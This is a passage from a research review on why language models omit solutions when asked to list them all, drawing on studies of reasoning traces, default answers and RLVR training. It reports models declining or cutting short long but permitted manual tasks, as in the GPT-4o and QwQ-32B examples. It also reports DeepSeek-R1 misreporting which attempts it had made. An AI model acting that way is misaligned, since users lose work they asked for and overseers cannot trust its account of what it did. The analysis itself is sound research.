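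Chen and colleagues attribute the 14B model's remaining gap to difficulty in constructing the set. But the form still requires the model to judge 15 words in one reply, which alone lowered the 14B model's score by 0.144, according to the table above. The form's requirements may also have caused some of the rest, since the 7B model failed to produce a usable form 12% of the time. The researchers did not try the form with the 72B model, the only one for which skipping and stopping could explain most of the gap.

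*LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (2025) provides further evidence that a large model can pick out matching items without writing anything. It studies attention heads, which control how much a model draws on each earlier token. In Llama-70B, some of these heads consistently focused on the list items that met a stated condition. When the researchers transferred part of a head's internal state from one prompt to another, the head focused on the items that met the first prompt's condition. This suggests that the model had a general way of selecting items, but it may still leave some of the items it selects out of its written list.

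### Letting the model reason first

All of these gaps come from models that answered without reasoning first. In July 2026, Chen and colleagues also tested two commercial models on the word lists, with reasoning off and then on at low effort. With reasoning off, GPT-5.1 scored 0.673 when listing and 0.932 when judging, a gap of 0.259. Reasoning raised its listing score to 0.976 and reduced the gap to 0.008, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. It reduced the gap for Claude Opus 4.8 from 0.080 to 0.035.

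The researchers think reasoning lets the model judge the words one by one against the rule before it writes the list. This is plausible and fits the 72B model's improvement when it labelled every word, but the evidence consists only of scores and includes no analysis of the reasoning.

The result also limits how much the listing gap can explain about MuSoBench, where Qwen3-8B found only 21% of the valid subsets with its thinking mode on. A model can go through 15 words in a few lines, but when it reasons about a subset-sum puzzle, it has to generate the candidates itself and can still skip branches or stop too soon.

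Reasoning helped less reliably when the task gave no simple rule to apply. Chen and colleagues also asked models to write tests for a computer function from its description, and treated the programs that passed those tests as the set the model had defined. Reasoning reduced Opus 4.8's gap between judging programs and writing tests from 0.274 to 0.096, but did not reduce GPT-5.1's. These failures differ from omissions in a list. In an audit of the 14B model's tests, 70% of the suites ran properly but rejected a known correct program because they checked for the wrong behaviour.

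### Why reviewers miss omissions

A model that can recognise the words it left out may still fail to recover them when it reviews its list, because it has to think of a missing word before it can check it. Chen and colleagues show that even a perfect judge of single candidates would not solve this problem. Any unchecked candidate outside the list could be a missing solution. A reviewer who knew that there were five solutions would know that a list of four was incomplete, but not which solution to add.

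This argument also applies to human reviewers. It matters most when the candidates are numerous or unknown, because a reviewer with a list of 15 words can check every one.

To measure the difference, the researchers took 240 lists of words that share a meaning, from the lexical database WordNet. They left each list complete, added two wrong words or deleted two valid ones, then asked a model to name any words to remove or add.

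| Reviewing model | Added wrong words caught | Deleted words recovered | Words it added to each complete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.6% | 10.0% | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86.0% | 14.8% | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86.0% | 37.5% | 5.46 |

The 7B and 14B models caught wrong words about six to seven times as often as they recovered deleted ones. The ratio for the 72B model was only 2.3, but that model also suggested more than five extra words for lists that were already complete. Some of those suggestions may have been correct, because WordNet does not contain every synonym. The task also required the model to recall the missing words, which makes it harder than checking a puzzle.

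A second version removed both problems by using the 15-word lists, with all the candidates visible. GPT-5.1 caught 94% of the added words and 64% of the deleted ones, but it also proposed removals from 64% of the correct lists and additions to 54% of them. Chen and colleagues subtracted these false-alarm rates from the detection rates, which left 30 percentage points for added words and 9 for deleted words. The 9 points could be due to chance.

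The subtraction is probably too large, since a stray addition would usually not be the word the researchers had deleted. Omissions were harder to find even in the uncorrected figures, but the difference is much smaller than six or seven to one.

Models can have trouble identifying omissions even when they are given the complete text. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models an original text and a copy with some lines deleted, and asked which lines were missing. On poems, three of the models had F1 scores close to 99.5% when finding inserted lines, but only between about 30% and 74% when finding missing ones.

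Fu and colleagues suggest that a model's attention has nothing to focus on where text is absent. In support, they found that placing a marker at each gap raised scores by 35.7% on average. But the markers also indicated where to look, so scores could have risen because the task was easier. The tests used models from early 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) studied the problem without a complete copy for comparison. Models read the transcript of a medical consultation and a note summarising it. The notes come in pairs that differ by a single error, and the main score is how often a model rates the flawed note lower, with ties counting as half, so guessing would score 0.5. Eight review methods scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an addition or alteration, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission.

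The reviewers did better when Fox and colleagues turned the search for omissions into a series of judgements. One model call listed the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, and another checked whether each fact appeared in the note. This scored 0.786 on omissions on a held-out set of pairs, against about 0.6 for the best of the eight methods. When assessing notes individually, a version of this procedure flagged only 25% of those with an omission, and 3% of complete ones. A single prompt that told the model to do the same thing, with room to reason, flagged 37% and 6%.

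Fox and colleagues also cite an earlier study of physicians who reviewed messages that an AI system had drafted for patients. The physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. The task was different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that reviewers need not be much worse at noticing omissions than factual errors.

### Omissions in answer keys

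Chen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a system that produced school test questions. The system had 43,227 scored items written by ten language models. The key for each fill-in-the-blank question had to list every acceptable answer, and an automated evaluator flagged 316 omissions and 33 wrong inclusions in those keys, or about ten to one.

The ratio depends on a model judge that was often inconsistent. When the researchers reran the judge on open-format items it had marked as failed, it gave the same verdict only 25% of the time. They treat the ratio as evidence of a direction, not a reliable rate, and no human has checked the classification.

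The system had a model criticise and revise each key before use. Over successive rounds, wrong inclusions became less common and omissions more common, so this process probably also contributed to the imbalance in the count.

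## What written reasoning shows about skipped and abandoned search

Reasoning models usually write out much of their search before they answer, and several groups have read that text to find where solutions were lost, which the final list does not show. *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) sorts the errors in this written reasoning into eight types, four of which bear most directly on incomplete lists.

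### Making a search checkable

Ordinary reasoning is hard to check because a model can describe the same step in many ways. Lu and colleagues therefore chose eight tasks with standard solving procedures and gave each task a small set of commands. The tasks include factorising a number, listing every distinct ordering of a list with repeated items, and the 24 game, in which the player uses arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers.

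In the ordering task, the model writes a CHECK line for each partial or complete ordering it reaches and a BACKTRACK line when it returns to a shorter one. The worked example in the prompt takes 18 lines to find the three orderings of [1, 3, 1]. A program can compare the model's trace with the correct one line by line to find where they differ.

The models could reason freely first and then had to put the trace in their final answer. The program therefore checks an account that the model wrote after its search, which may differ from what the model did.

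### Four ways to go wrong

A "procedure omission" is a search that ends too soon or skips a region it needed to cover. One problem asked for the largest number in every run of five adjacent numbers in a list of 30, which has 26 such runs. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B miscounted the list as 29 numbers, correctly calculated that 29 numbers would give 25 runs, and stopped after the 25th. It then counted its results, got 25, and concluded that its answer was right.

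"Incorrect backtracking" means returning to the wrong earlier point. Lu and colleagues gave QwQ-32B a list of eight 1s and one 2, which has nine distinct orderings, one for each position of the 2. (Their answer key says eight, apparently by mistake.) The model correctly calculated that there were nine. But after writing the ordering with the 2 at the end, it backed up through all the 1s without trying the 2 anywhere in between, then put the 2 first. Its answer contained two of the nine orderings.

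This case involved another problem besides backtracking. QwQ-32B wrote in its reasoning that the full trace would be extremely long and cited time constraints, then submitted an answer it described as incomplete. A complete trace in the required format has 108 lines, which would take a few thousand tokens, well under the limit of 32,768. The model seems to have stopped at least partly because the answer was long to write out.

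A "state revisitation" is a return to something the model has already tried. Given 12, 13, 2 and 8 in the 24 game, Claude 3.7 Sonnet calculated three times that 12 + 13 − 8 + 2 makes 19, once with the terms in a different order. Repeats use up tokens, though they don't remove solutions. QwQ-32B repeated the same loop 90 times on these numbers and ran out of tokens before it could answer.

In an "unfaithful conclusion", the final answer contradicts the reasoning or leaves out part of it. DeepSeek-R1 solved the same puzzle with (13 − (12 − 2)) × 8, but when it reported its earlier attempts, it omitted the real ones and listed two that weren't part of its search. This error didn't affect the solution, but in a task that asks for every solution, the same kind of error could leave out some that the model had already found.

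Lu and colleagues give examples of these errors but no rate for each type. They compare six models by coverage, or recall, which is the share of distinct orderings that a model found. Coverage eventually fell for every model as the number of orderings grew, and it fell faster for the smaller models. The curves do not show which errors were responsible. The output limit could have contributed, as it could have in MuSoBench, because even seven different numbers have 5,040 orderings.

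The procedure omission category also includes both stopping early and skipping a branch, two of the causes of incomplete lists described earlier. Even a rate for that category would not show how often models stopped too soon.

### Missing solutions without stopping early

Lu and colleagues use a simple formula to show why skipped branches are easy to overlook when a task needs only one solution. It describes a search through a tree of depth *d* that contains *m* solutions, with two options at each branch point. The searcher sometimes overlooks an option, and it keeps any given branch with probability *q*. To reach a particular solution, it must keep all *d* − 1 branches on the way there, which has probability *q*^(*d*−1). The probability of finding at least one solution is then

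$$1-\bigl(1-q^{\,d-1}\bigr)^m.$$

The same assumptions give the probability of finding all of them, which is

$$q^{\,m(d-1)},$$

and an average recall of *q*^(*d*−1). The table shows the results for five solutions at a depth of 10.

| Chance of keeping each branch | Finds at least one solution | Finds all five | Average recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 91.4% | 0.9% | 38.7% |
| 95% | 99.3% | 9.9% | 63.0% |
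| 99% | over 99.9% | 63.6% | 91.4% |

A searcher that keeps 95% of branches would score almost perfectly on a test that asks for any one solution, but it would list every solution only about one time in ten.

The calculation treats the solutions as independent, but real branches share ancestors. A searcher that drops a branch near the root loses every solution below it. If two solutions separate only at the last branch point and *q* is 95%, the chance of finding both is about 60%, compared with 40% if their paths had nothing in common. Shared branches therefore make the searcher more likely to find every solution than the table indicates, and also more likely to find none. They don't change average recall, which depends only on the chance of reaching each solution.

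The searcher in this calculation stops only after exploring every branch it kept, but it still misses more than a third of the solutions on average when it keeps 95% of branches. Low recall alone therefore doesn't prove that a search stopped prematurely. At this depth, keeping about 84% of branches would be enough to produce the 21% recall that Qwen3-8B had on MuSoBench's subset-sum puzzles. The model may have lost solutions this way, but it could also have stopped early.

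### Dropped branches in real reasoning

*Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025) examined DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on problems about finding a path through a network. In five of 20 samples, the model missed one of the two connections leading out of the starting point and so ignored everything beyond it. It could then search the remaining branch correctly and report that no path existed. Each later step was consistent with the one before, so the rest of the reasoning would not have revealed the mistake.

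*ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined abandoned branches more systematically. It tested Qwen3-8B, one of the models in MuSoBench, on logic puzzles, the 24 game and planning problems. Another language model translated each step of Qwen3-8B's reasoning into a standard operation, and a program assembled these operations into a tree. The program could also calculate whether a correct solution was still reachable from any point in the tree, which showed whether the model had given up on a promising branch or was right to leave a dead end.

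In about 20% to 70% of cases, depending on the task, Qwen3-8B returned to promising branches it had abandoned. It returned far less often to promising branches it had wrongly rejected. This difference matters for incomplete lists because a model has less reason to revisit a branch it has marked as impossible.

Neither abandoned branches nor false rejections were clearly associated with wrong answers. Compared with runs of the same length on the same task, the odds of a wrong answer were 1.07 times as high in runs with an abandoned branch and 0.87 times as high in runs with a false rejection. The model could often reach the answer another way, so the errors mainly added tokens. Abandoning a branch matters more when a task asks for all solutions, because finding one solution by another route does not recover a different solution on the abandoned branch.

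The evidence on abandonment is weaker than on other errors. Four expert annotators confirmed only 32% of the steps that the system flagged as giving up too soon, compared with 78% of those it flagged as unsupported deductions. The true number of abandoned branches may therefore be well below the system's count. Searching the reasoning for phrases such as "alternatively" is also unreliable, since half of the steps it flagged as premature switches left branches that could no longer succeed.

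Li and colleagues also found that between a sixth and a third of failed runs had contained a complete, correct solution. The model went on searching or checking, and most of these runs then ended with a wrong answer or ran out of tokens, so stopping sooner would have helped. In a find-all task, a model has to continue after each solution while keeping the ones it has found, and these runs suggest that it can fail to keep them.

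### Less reasoning on harder puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence that models cut their work short. It tested reasoning models on four puzzles of adjustable size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, the shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 127 for seven disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. Each puzzle requires only one solution, so recall doesn't apply, but writing it out can take a long time.

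The models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew, but began to write less near the size at which their accuracy fell almost to zero, even though most were far below their output limits. The drop in reasoning was largest in OpenAI's o3-mini and smaller in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Shojaee and colleagues interpret this drop as a basic limit on how well these models can use extra computation.

The amount of reasoning is an imperfect measure of search because the prompts told models to write out the full list of moves for every solution they explored in their reasoning. A model that stopped copying out lists of 1,000 moves would write much less, even if it considered just as many approaches. Some of Claude's failed attempts followed a different pattern, in which the model settled on a wrong solution early and wasted the rest of its reasoning on it.

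*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely by Claude Opus, attributes much of the collapse to the design of the tests. At about 10 tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit leaves room for a Tower of Hanoi solution with 12 disks but not 13. Some of the river-crossing puzzles were impossible to solve, so a model that recognised this would still have been marked wrong. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed the impossible puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi problems with more than 12 disks.

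The output limit cannot explain the failures on smaller towers. A solution for eight disks needs about 2,550 tokens, or 4% of the 64,000-token limit. Lawsen acknowledges that most models collapsed before nine disks and suggests that they stopped because they misjudged how much they could write. In a replication posted on Twitter, one model wrote that the pattern continued but that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

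Lawsen also asked several models to write a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and they did so very accurately, though in only a few trials. This suggests that they had learned the method, but it doesn't show that they could carry out the 32,767 moves themselves. Programs for this well-known puzzle also probably appear in their training data.

In their revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues reply that the models made mistakes long before their lists of moves ended. With eight disks, the first illegal move typically came after about 40 or 50 of the 255 moves. A model that was only abbreviating would have written a correct beginning and then stopped. Models also failed on river crossings that needed just 11 moves, so length can hardly have been the problem there. Although the researchers analysed only responses in the requested format, which may have excluded some refusals,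 these results are good evidence that many failures were errors in the solution itself.

Small errors can make accuracy collapse suddenly without any change in strategy. If a language model gets each move right 99% of the time, its chance of completing the puzzle is 73% with five disks, 28% with seven, 8% with eight and almost zero with ten. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reports that a model of accumulating random errors fits the drop in accuracy on a version of the puzzle with shuffled disk labels. Shojaee and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1's accuracy still collapsed when it always output the most probable token. This rules out random token choice as the main cause, but a language model can still make errors in its internal calculations.

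In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested whether models did better when they wrote more, using puzzles that required keeping exact track of a sequence of rearrangements. Encouraging longer answers in the prompt raised accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points, and further training on reasoning of the best length raised it by 0.9. If reluctance to write at length had been the main obstacle, the prompt should have helped more. Guo and colleagues instead attribute the failures to errors that become more likely as the reasoning gets longer.

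A single response can combine an error with an early stop. In an example from *BeyondBench* (2025), Qwen3-4B attempted the Tower of Hanoi with seven disks. Its first 22 moves were correct, but the 23rd was illegal, and it made more invalid moves before declaring the puzzle finished at move 63. The correct solution has 127 moves. A six-disk puzzle takes 63, so the model may have stopped at a length familiar from that puzzle.

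### Reluctance to write everything out

Sometimes a model stops before the task becomes difficult. *The refusal problem in large language models*, a July 2025 blog post by Goedecke, describes asking GPT-4o to spell every number from 0 to 1,000 in French and count the letters in each. The model would object to the amount of output or offer a sample, but it could do the task in blocks of 20 if the user kept replying "continue".

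The reply "continue" contains no information about the answer, so the model must already have been able to produce at least the next block. The reply also gives the model no reason to recheck a branch it has wrongly ruled out, so it separates reluctance from a skipped branch more clearly than recall can.

Goedecke suggests several possible causes. Training data may contain few long, repetitive outputs, or human raters may have marked such outputs down when developers trained the models as assistants. Goedecke favors the explanation that models imitate people, who would rarely count to 1,000 on request, but does not test these explanations against one another in the post.

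A later post, *AI models need moral support to make discoveries* (Goedecke, 2026), makes the same argument about the Tower of Hanoi. It quotes DeepSeek-R1 as writing that a ten-disk solution has 1,023 moves and that "generating all those moves manually is impossible". At 10 tokens per move, the full solution would take about 10,000 tokens, well within the limit that Shojaee and colleagues set. Goedecke concludes that the main problem in their study was that models declined to proceed.

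One of Goedecke's own experiments suggests that this is overstated. Goedecke tested an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model that had been modified to remove its tendency to refuse requests. It attempted the eight-disk puzzle but failed about halfway through because it had a separate difficulty in carrying out the moves. This was an informal test of one small model, but it is consistent with the early illegal moves that Shojaee and colleagues found.

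By 2026, according to Goedecke, models mostly no longer showed this reluctance and would reliably carry out long manual tasks, including counting to 100 in English and French. Their behavior without tools is harder to judge because newer models often write a program to produce the output. Goedecke had difficulty getting GPT-5.6 Sol to do such tasks by hand.

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six somewhat newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine kinds of puzzle. Accuracy still often fell by more than 50% once the puzzles passed a certain size, and longer reasoning did not reliably help. The models sometimes broke rules, lost track of the puzzle's state, or stopped reasoning too soon. If reluctance has largely disappeared, as Goedecke reports, it cannot account for most of these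 failures.

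## Which solution comes first, and how training narrows the choice

A search that stops at its first solution omits all the others, so it matters which solution comes first. In *Many Solutions, One Answer*, Hou and Tang (2026) studied this by asking models for a single solution to puzzles with several. In their main puzzles, five entities, E1 to E5, must each take a different value from V1 to V5, and a list of facts such as "E1 is not in V2" rules out some of the pairings. They used 72 of these symbolic puzzles, 24 each with two, four and six solutions. They also used 48 logic puzzles about houses and their occupants, removing clues until each puzzle had two to four solutions.

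The prompt allows any solution that fits the facts and, in the symbolic puzzles, tells the model not to give multiple final answers. Three main models answered each puzzle 32 times: Qwen3-1.7B with its thinking mode on, Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct (OLMo) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The larger gpt-oss-120b took some of the tests.

### Default solutions

A model's default solution is the valid solution it gives most often when any one would do. Every model gave its default far more often than it would have if it had chosen evenly among the valid solutions.

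| Puzzles | Default's share of valid answers | Share expected from even choice |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic, two solutions | 78–88% | 57% |
| Symbolic, six solutions | 58–72% | 26% |
| Houses, four solutions | 65–78% | 35% |

The expected share for six solutions is higher than one in six because, in 32 random draws, some solution will come up more often than the rest by luck.

Any two of the main models had the same default on 63% to 81% of the symbolic puzzles, compared with about 30% if one of the two had chosen at random. *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) compared models with people on puzzles of this kind. According to Hou and Tang's summary, the models' answers were less varied than people's and more alike from one model to another.

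### Reaching the rarely given solutions

If a model rarely gives a particular solution, it may be unable to work that solution out, or it may usually reach another one first. Hou and Tang distinguished these possibilities by adding facts that left only one solution. In one of their two-solution puzzles, E1 can take V1 or V3, and either choice determines where everything else goes. Adding the fact that E1 is in V3 therefore leaves a single solution.

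When an extra fact left only one solution to a symbolic puzzle, the models produced that solution 95% to 100% of the time on average, even when it made up only 4% to 10% of their answers without the fact. They succeeded less often on the house puzzles, 77% to 100% of the time, but they reached other solutions about as reliably as their default ones.

The extra facts also make the puzzle easier, because once E1 is in V3, the rest follows by elimination and the model no longer has to choose a branch. The test shows that a model can complete a branch it is given, whereas listing every solution requires it to enter that branch unprompted.

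OLMo could still find other solutions after it had seen one answer. When the researchers kept an earlier answer in the conversation and asked again, OLMo repeated that answer 15 or 33 percentage points more often, depending on how they had chosen it. But when extra facts pointed to the other solutions, OLMo's success rate at finding them changed by less than one percentage point.

### A search order that predicts the default

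Hou and Tang could often predict the default by assuming a depth-first search that starts with the entity that has the fewest possible values, tries values in the order the puzzle states them, and reports the first complete solution. Programs that solve constraint puzzles often choose entities this way because it exposes dead ends early.

A smaller, made-up puzzle shows how the order of a search affects which solution comes first. Ann, Ben and Cal must each take a different slot from 1, 2 and 3, and Ben cannot take slot 3, which leaves four solutions. A search that assigns people in alphabetical order and tries slots in the order listed first finds Ann in slot 1, Ben in 2 and Cal in 3. If it starts with Ben, the most restricted person, it first finds Ben in slot 1, Ann in 2 and Cal in 3. If the puzzle also lists the slots as 3, 2, 1, it first finds Ben in slot 2, Ann in 3 and Cal in 1.

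The researchers developed this account on the 72 symbolic puzzles, then tested it on 48 new ones, each shown in four versions. They fixed their predictions before running the models. The table covers the versions in which the two searches lead to different solutions.

| Model | Answers matching fewest-values-first | Answers matching name order |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48% | 11% |
| OLMo | 48% | 12% |
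| gpt-oss-20b | 42% | 16% |

The gap for gpt-oss-120b was 40 points. These are good results for such a simple account, although about 40% of the main models' answers matched neither search. Across all versions, the fewest-values-first search predicted the most frequent answer 63% to 69% of the time, compared with 21% for a random guess. The test puzzles were not entirely new, since 28 of the 48 had the same underlying structure as an earlier puzzle.

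Changing the order of the values provides stronger evidence because it tests a cause. Hou and Tang replaced V1 to V5 with arbitrary words and reversed the order in which the prompt introduced them. This moved 38 to 42 percentage points of the answers towards the solution that the search would now reach first. Reversing the order of each entity's excluded values moved only 4 to 7 points. An ordered search would behave this way, since it tries the values in sequence but has to respect every exclusion, whatever order they are listed in. Telling the models which order to follow for both entities and values moved answers by 39 to 72 points.

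None of this establishes what happens inside the models. In these puzzles, the entity with the fewest possible values is also the one mentioned in the most facts, so a model that started with the most-mentioned entity would give the same answers. The written reasoning gives mixed support. In 18 of 23 OLMo responses, but only 10 of 24 from gpt-oss-20b, the first value the model guessed was the one the search would have tried first.

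The final answer was also not settled from the start. Hou and Tang cut the reasoning off at different points and had the model continue from each cut 16 times. On puzzles with six solutions, at least nine in ten continuations typically reached the original answer only when the cut came 70% to 80% of the way through the reasoning. The share of continuations reaching that answer jumped by 11 to 44 points at the first guess.

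Stopping at the first solution is correct here because the prompt asks for only one, so the study can't explain why a model would stop there when asked for all of them. When the researchers did ask the main models to list every solution, in 70% to 80% of lists the first entry was the one that the fewest-values-first search predicts. Name order did nearly as well, at 57% to 64%, since the two searches often agree. If models follow the fewest-values-first order further down the list and then stop early, they should mostly omit solutions that this search reaches late, though the study did not test this.

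### Getting different answers by changing the order

If the order determines the answer, shuffling the order should produce more variety. Hou and Tang measured variety by the effective number of solutions. If *q*(*w*) is the share of valid answers that give solution *w*, this number is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_w q(w)^2}.$$

The effective number of solutions is 6 if a model spreads its answers evenly over six solutions and 1 if it always gives the same one. A model that gives one solution 65% of the time and each of the other five 7% of the time has an effective number of about 2.2. The researchers divide the effective number by the number of valid solutions to get what they call breadth, which is 37% here.

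| Change to the request | Change in breadth, symbolic puzzles | Change in breadth, house puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle how the puzzle is presented | +28 to +39 points | +13 to +26 points |
| Specify a random search order | +26 to +42 points | +11 to +24 points |
| Ask for a random choice of solution | −2 to +2 points | +1 to +5 points |
| Raise the temperature by 0.25 | +2 to +9 points | up to +9 points |

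On symbolic puzzles with six solutions, shuffling raised Qwen3-1.7B's effective number of solutions from about 2.5 to 4.6, while the share of valid answers fell only from 98.4% to 97.0%. Neither kind of reordering lowered that share by more than about four percentage points in any model. Raising the temperature by 0.5 left OLMo and gpt-oss-20b with almost no valid answers.

The failure of the random-choice instruction fits the search account. A model that reports the first solution it finds will report the same one each time if the puzzle and the search order stay the same, even when told to choose at random. The account is less complete for the house puzzles, where the models still gave their defaults 11 to 13 points more often after shuffling than the researchers had forecast. Something besides the shuffled orders must contribute.

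### Rewarding one accepted answer

Training may encourage a model to settle on one solution. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model writes several responses to a problem, and an automatic check gives each a reward, usually 1 if the final answer is accepted and 0 if it is rejected. Training then makes the accepted responses more likely.

Suppose a training problem asks for one subset that sums to 62. A response that gives {14, 48} gets the full reward. Continuing until {22, 40} is also found adds no reward, and reasoning models sometimes lose a correct solution when they keep searching. If that happens 5% of the time, the expected reward drops from 1 to 0.95. Training on many such problems could teach a model to stop once it has an acceptable solution. If the check accepted only complete lists, training would instead reward searching to the end.

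This kind of reward could also make a model give the same solution each time, and researchers have mostly measured this second effect. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces ModeBench, a benchmark in which the check also identifies which solution a response contains. Its five kinds of task include colouring a graph so that no connected points match and choosing ingredients that meet nutritional limits. In some other tasks, different routes to the same answer count as different solutions.

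Training Qwen2.5-3B with three RLVR methods on each of the five tasks made its correct answers less varied in 14 of the 15 combinations. The clearest case was a task that asks for short Python functions. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way. After training with the method that reduced this number most, it did so for 22.

The reward treats all correct solutions equally, so it may seem odd that training favours one. d'Aliberti and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which each possible answer *c* has an adjustable score *z*₍c₎ that determines its probability *π*₍c₎. If *P* is the total probability of a correct answer, the rate at which *P* grows with the score of a correct solution is

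$$\frac{\partial P}{\partial z_c} = \pi_c\,(1-P).$$

Training raises each correct solution's score in proportion to its current probability. For example, if one correct solution has a probability of 40%, another has 10%, and wrong answers make up the rest, the first solution's score rises four times as fast. The language model then produces that solution more often, which increases its lead. In the simplified model, the leading solution eventually has all the probability.

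Rare solutions also become hard to recover because the model learns only from the answers it writes during training. A solution with a 1% probability has about a 15% chance of appearing at least once in 16 responses.

To counter this, the researchers stored one example of each solution the model had found and kept training on the stored examples with equal weight. In experiments with Qwen2.5-0.5B, the chance that two correct answers to a problem would differ was 0.4% after ordinary training and 37% with stored examples. This supports the feedback explanation, but storing only the first solution found for each problem already raised the figure to 22%, so competition between solutions may be only part of the problem.

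Hou and Tang found no such narrowing from RLVR in a different model, Olmo 3 7B Think, whose developers released versions from successive stages of training. The default's average share was 64% after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses, 70% after training on preferences between responses, and still 70% after RLVR. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because d'Aliberti and colleagues trained small models repeatedly on 384 problems of the same kind as the test problems, which is much narrower training than ordinary RLVR. Olmo's answers were also already concentrated when RLVR began. Hou and Tang did not test Olmo before supervised fine-tuning, so the source of that concentration is unknown.

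The strongest models of 2026 also repeat themselves. d'Aliberti and colleagues tested seven of them, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and each had an average effective number of solutions below 1.5. On one level of the graph-colouring task, all 1,024 of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were correct, but eight attempts at a problem produced an average of 1.16 different colourings. With 512 attempts, the average was still below three at each of the three levels tested, although problems on the easiest level typically have about six solutions.

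These results can't show that RLVR caused the repetition, because there are no earlier versions of the models to compare. Each answer also came from a separate request, so the models couldn't see and avoid their earlier answers, whereas the models in *HypoSpace* apparently could.

### Solving more problems and finding more solutions

Research on RLVR often describes its effect as a loss of "coverage", which usually means the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts, also called pass@*k*. Some of the studies described earlier use the same word for recall. If a model answers {14, 48} in all 256 attempts at the ten-number puzzle, its pass@256 on that puzzle is 100%, but its recall is only 20% because it has found one of the five solutions.

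Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, measured coverage as pass@*k*. Models trained with RLVR solved more mathematics, programming and visual problems on the first attempt than their starting models did, but the starting models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model was ahead by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. In another experiment, first-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during RLVR, while pass@256 fell.

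Less random output explains only part of the loss. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the starting model's, but it still solved fewer problems than the starting model over many attempts. Training a model on reasoning written by a stronger one instead increased the number of problems it could solve.

The study shows that training can make a model less likely to produce useful lines of reasoning. It provides little evidence about how models list multiple solutions, because each mathematics problem has one correct answer and counts as solved after one successful attempt. A model could lose coverage in this sense and still list every solution to an easy puzzle.

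### Forks in the road

Training on examples can narrow a model's reasoning even without rewards. Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, attribute much of this narrowing to "forks in the road" in the training data. These are points where several next steps look reasonable, but the example takes one without explaining why.

One test of this used a puzzle in which two chains of equations start from the same variable and the question asks for the value at the end of one of them. Worked solutions in the training data ran either forwards or backwards. A model working forwards has to pick a chain in its first step, before anything it has written indicates which is right. A model working backwards starts from the variable in the question and follows that variable's definition, so it never has to choose.

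The researchers fine-tuned two small models, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and EvoLM-1B, on each kind of solution. With backward solutions, both models soon solved almost every puzzle, whether given one attempt or many. With forward solutions, first-attempt accuracy kept improving, but pass@*k* for larger *k* rose and then fell. The models also became highly confident about which chain to follow, even when they chose the wrong one. Reinforcement learning produced the same contrast between forward and backward solutions.

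Backward solutions might just be easier to learn, so Nguyen and colleagues added a line to the forward solutions that gave the reason for the first step. Both models then solved at least 99% of the puzzles within 32 attempts from the second pass through the data onwards. This is good evidence that the unexplained choice caused the loss. The added line also traced the chain back from the variable in the question, so the necessary search came before the choice.

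A second experiment used two datasets of school mathematics problems. In both, half the solutions were in ordinary language and half in Python code, but in the first dataset each problem had only one kind of solution, and in the second each problem had both. Pass@*k* at large *k* dropped sharply during training only with the first dataset. Training on both methods for the same problem apparently preserved more options than spreading them across different problems.

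The lost options were still partly available. When the researchers made a model begin its answer with one of its eight most likely opening tokens, chosen at random, it solved more problems over many attempts than with ordinary sampling. Raising the temperature worked less well early in training but nearly as well by the end. After the last pass, Qwen-2.5-0.5B solved 73% of problems within eight attempts with the varied openings and 72% at a temperature of 1.3. This fits Hou and Tang's finding that models can still reach solutions they seldom give, although the experiments measured only whether a model solved a problem at all.

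Training examples that follow only one successful path might also fail to teach a model to go back for the remaining solutions. This could plausibly cause incomplete lists, but Nguyen and colleagues did not ask their models to list solutions.

### Training on several answers at once

Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, tested the effect of single-answer rewards more directly by changing the reward. Their version asks for a set of *K* different answers in one response. If the correct answers form the set *Y*\*, the reward is

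$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[a_i \in Y^*],$$

which adds one point for each answer *a*ᵢ that is correct. A separate part of the reward discourages repeats. A second correct answer is now worth as much as the first.

They trained versions of Qwen3-8B with each kind of reward, then asked both for several answers. The table also includes the model without this training. The scores are averages per set of answers.

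| Task | No extra training | Single-answer reward | Multi-answer reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible medical diagnoses | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Different working programs | 0.91 | 0.95 | 1.35 |

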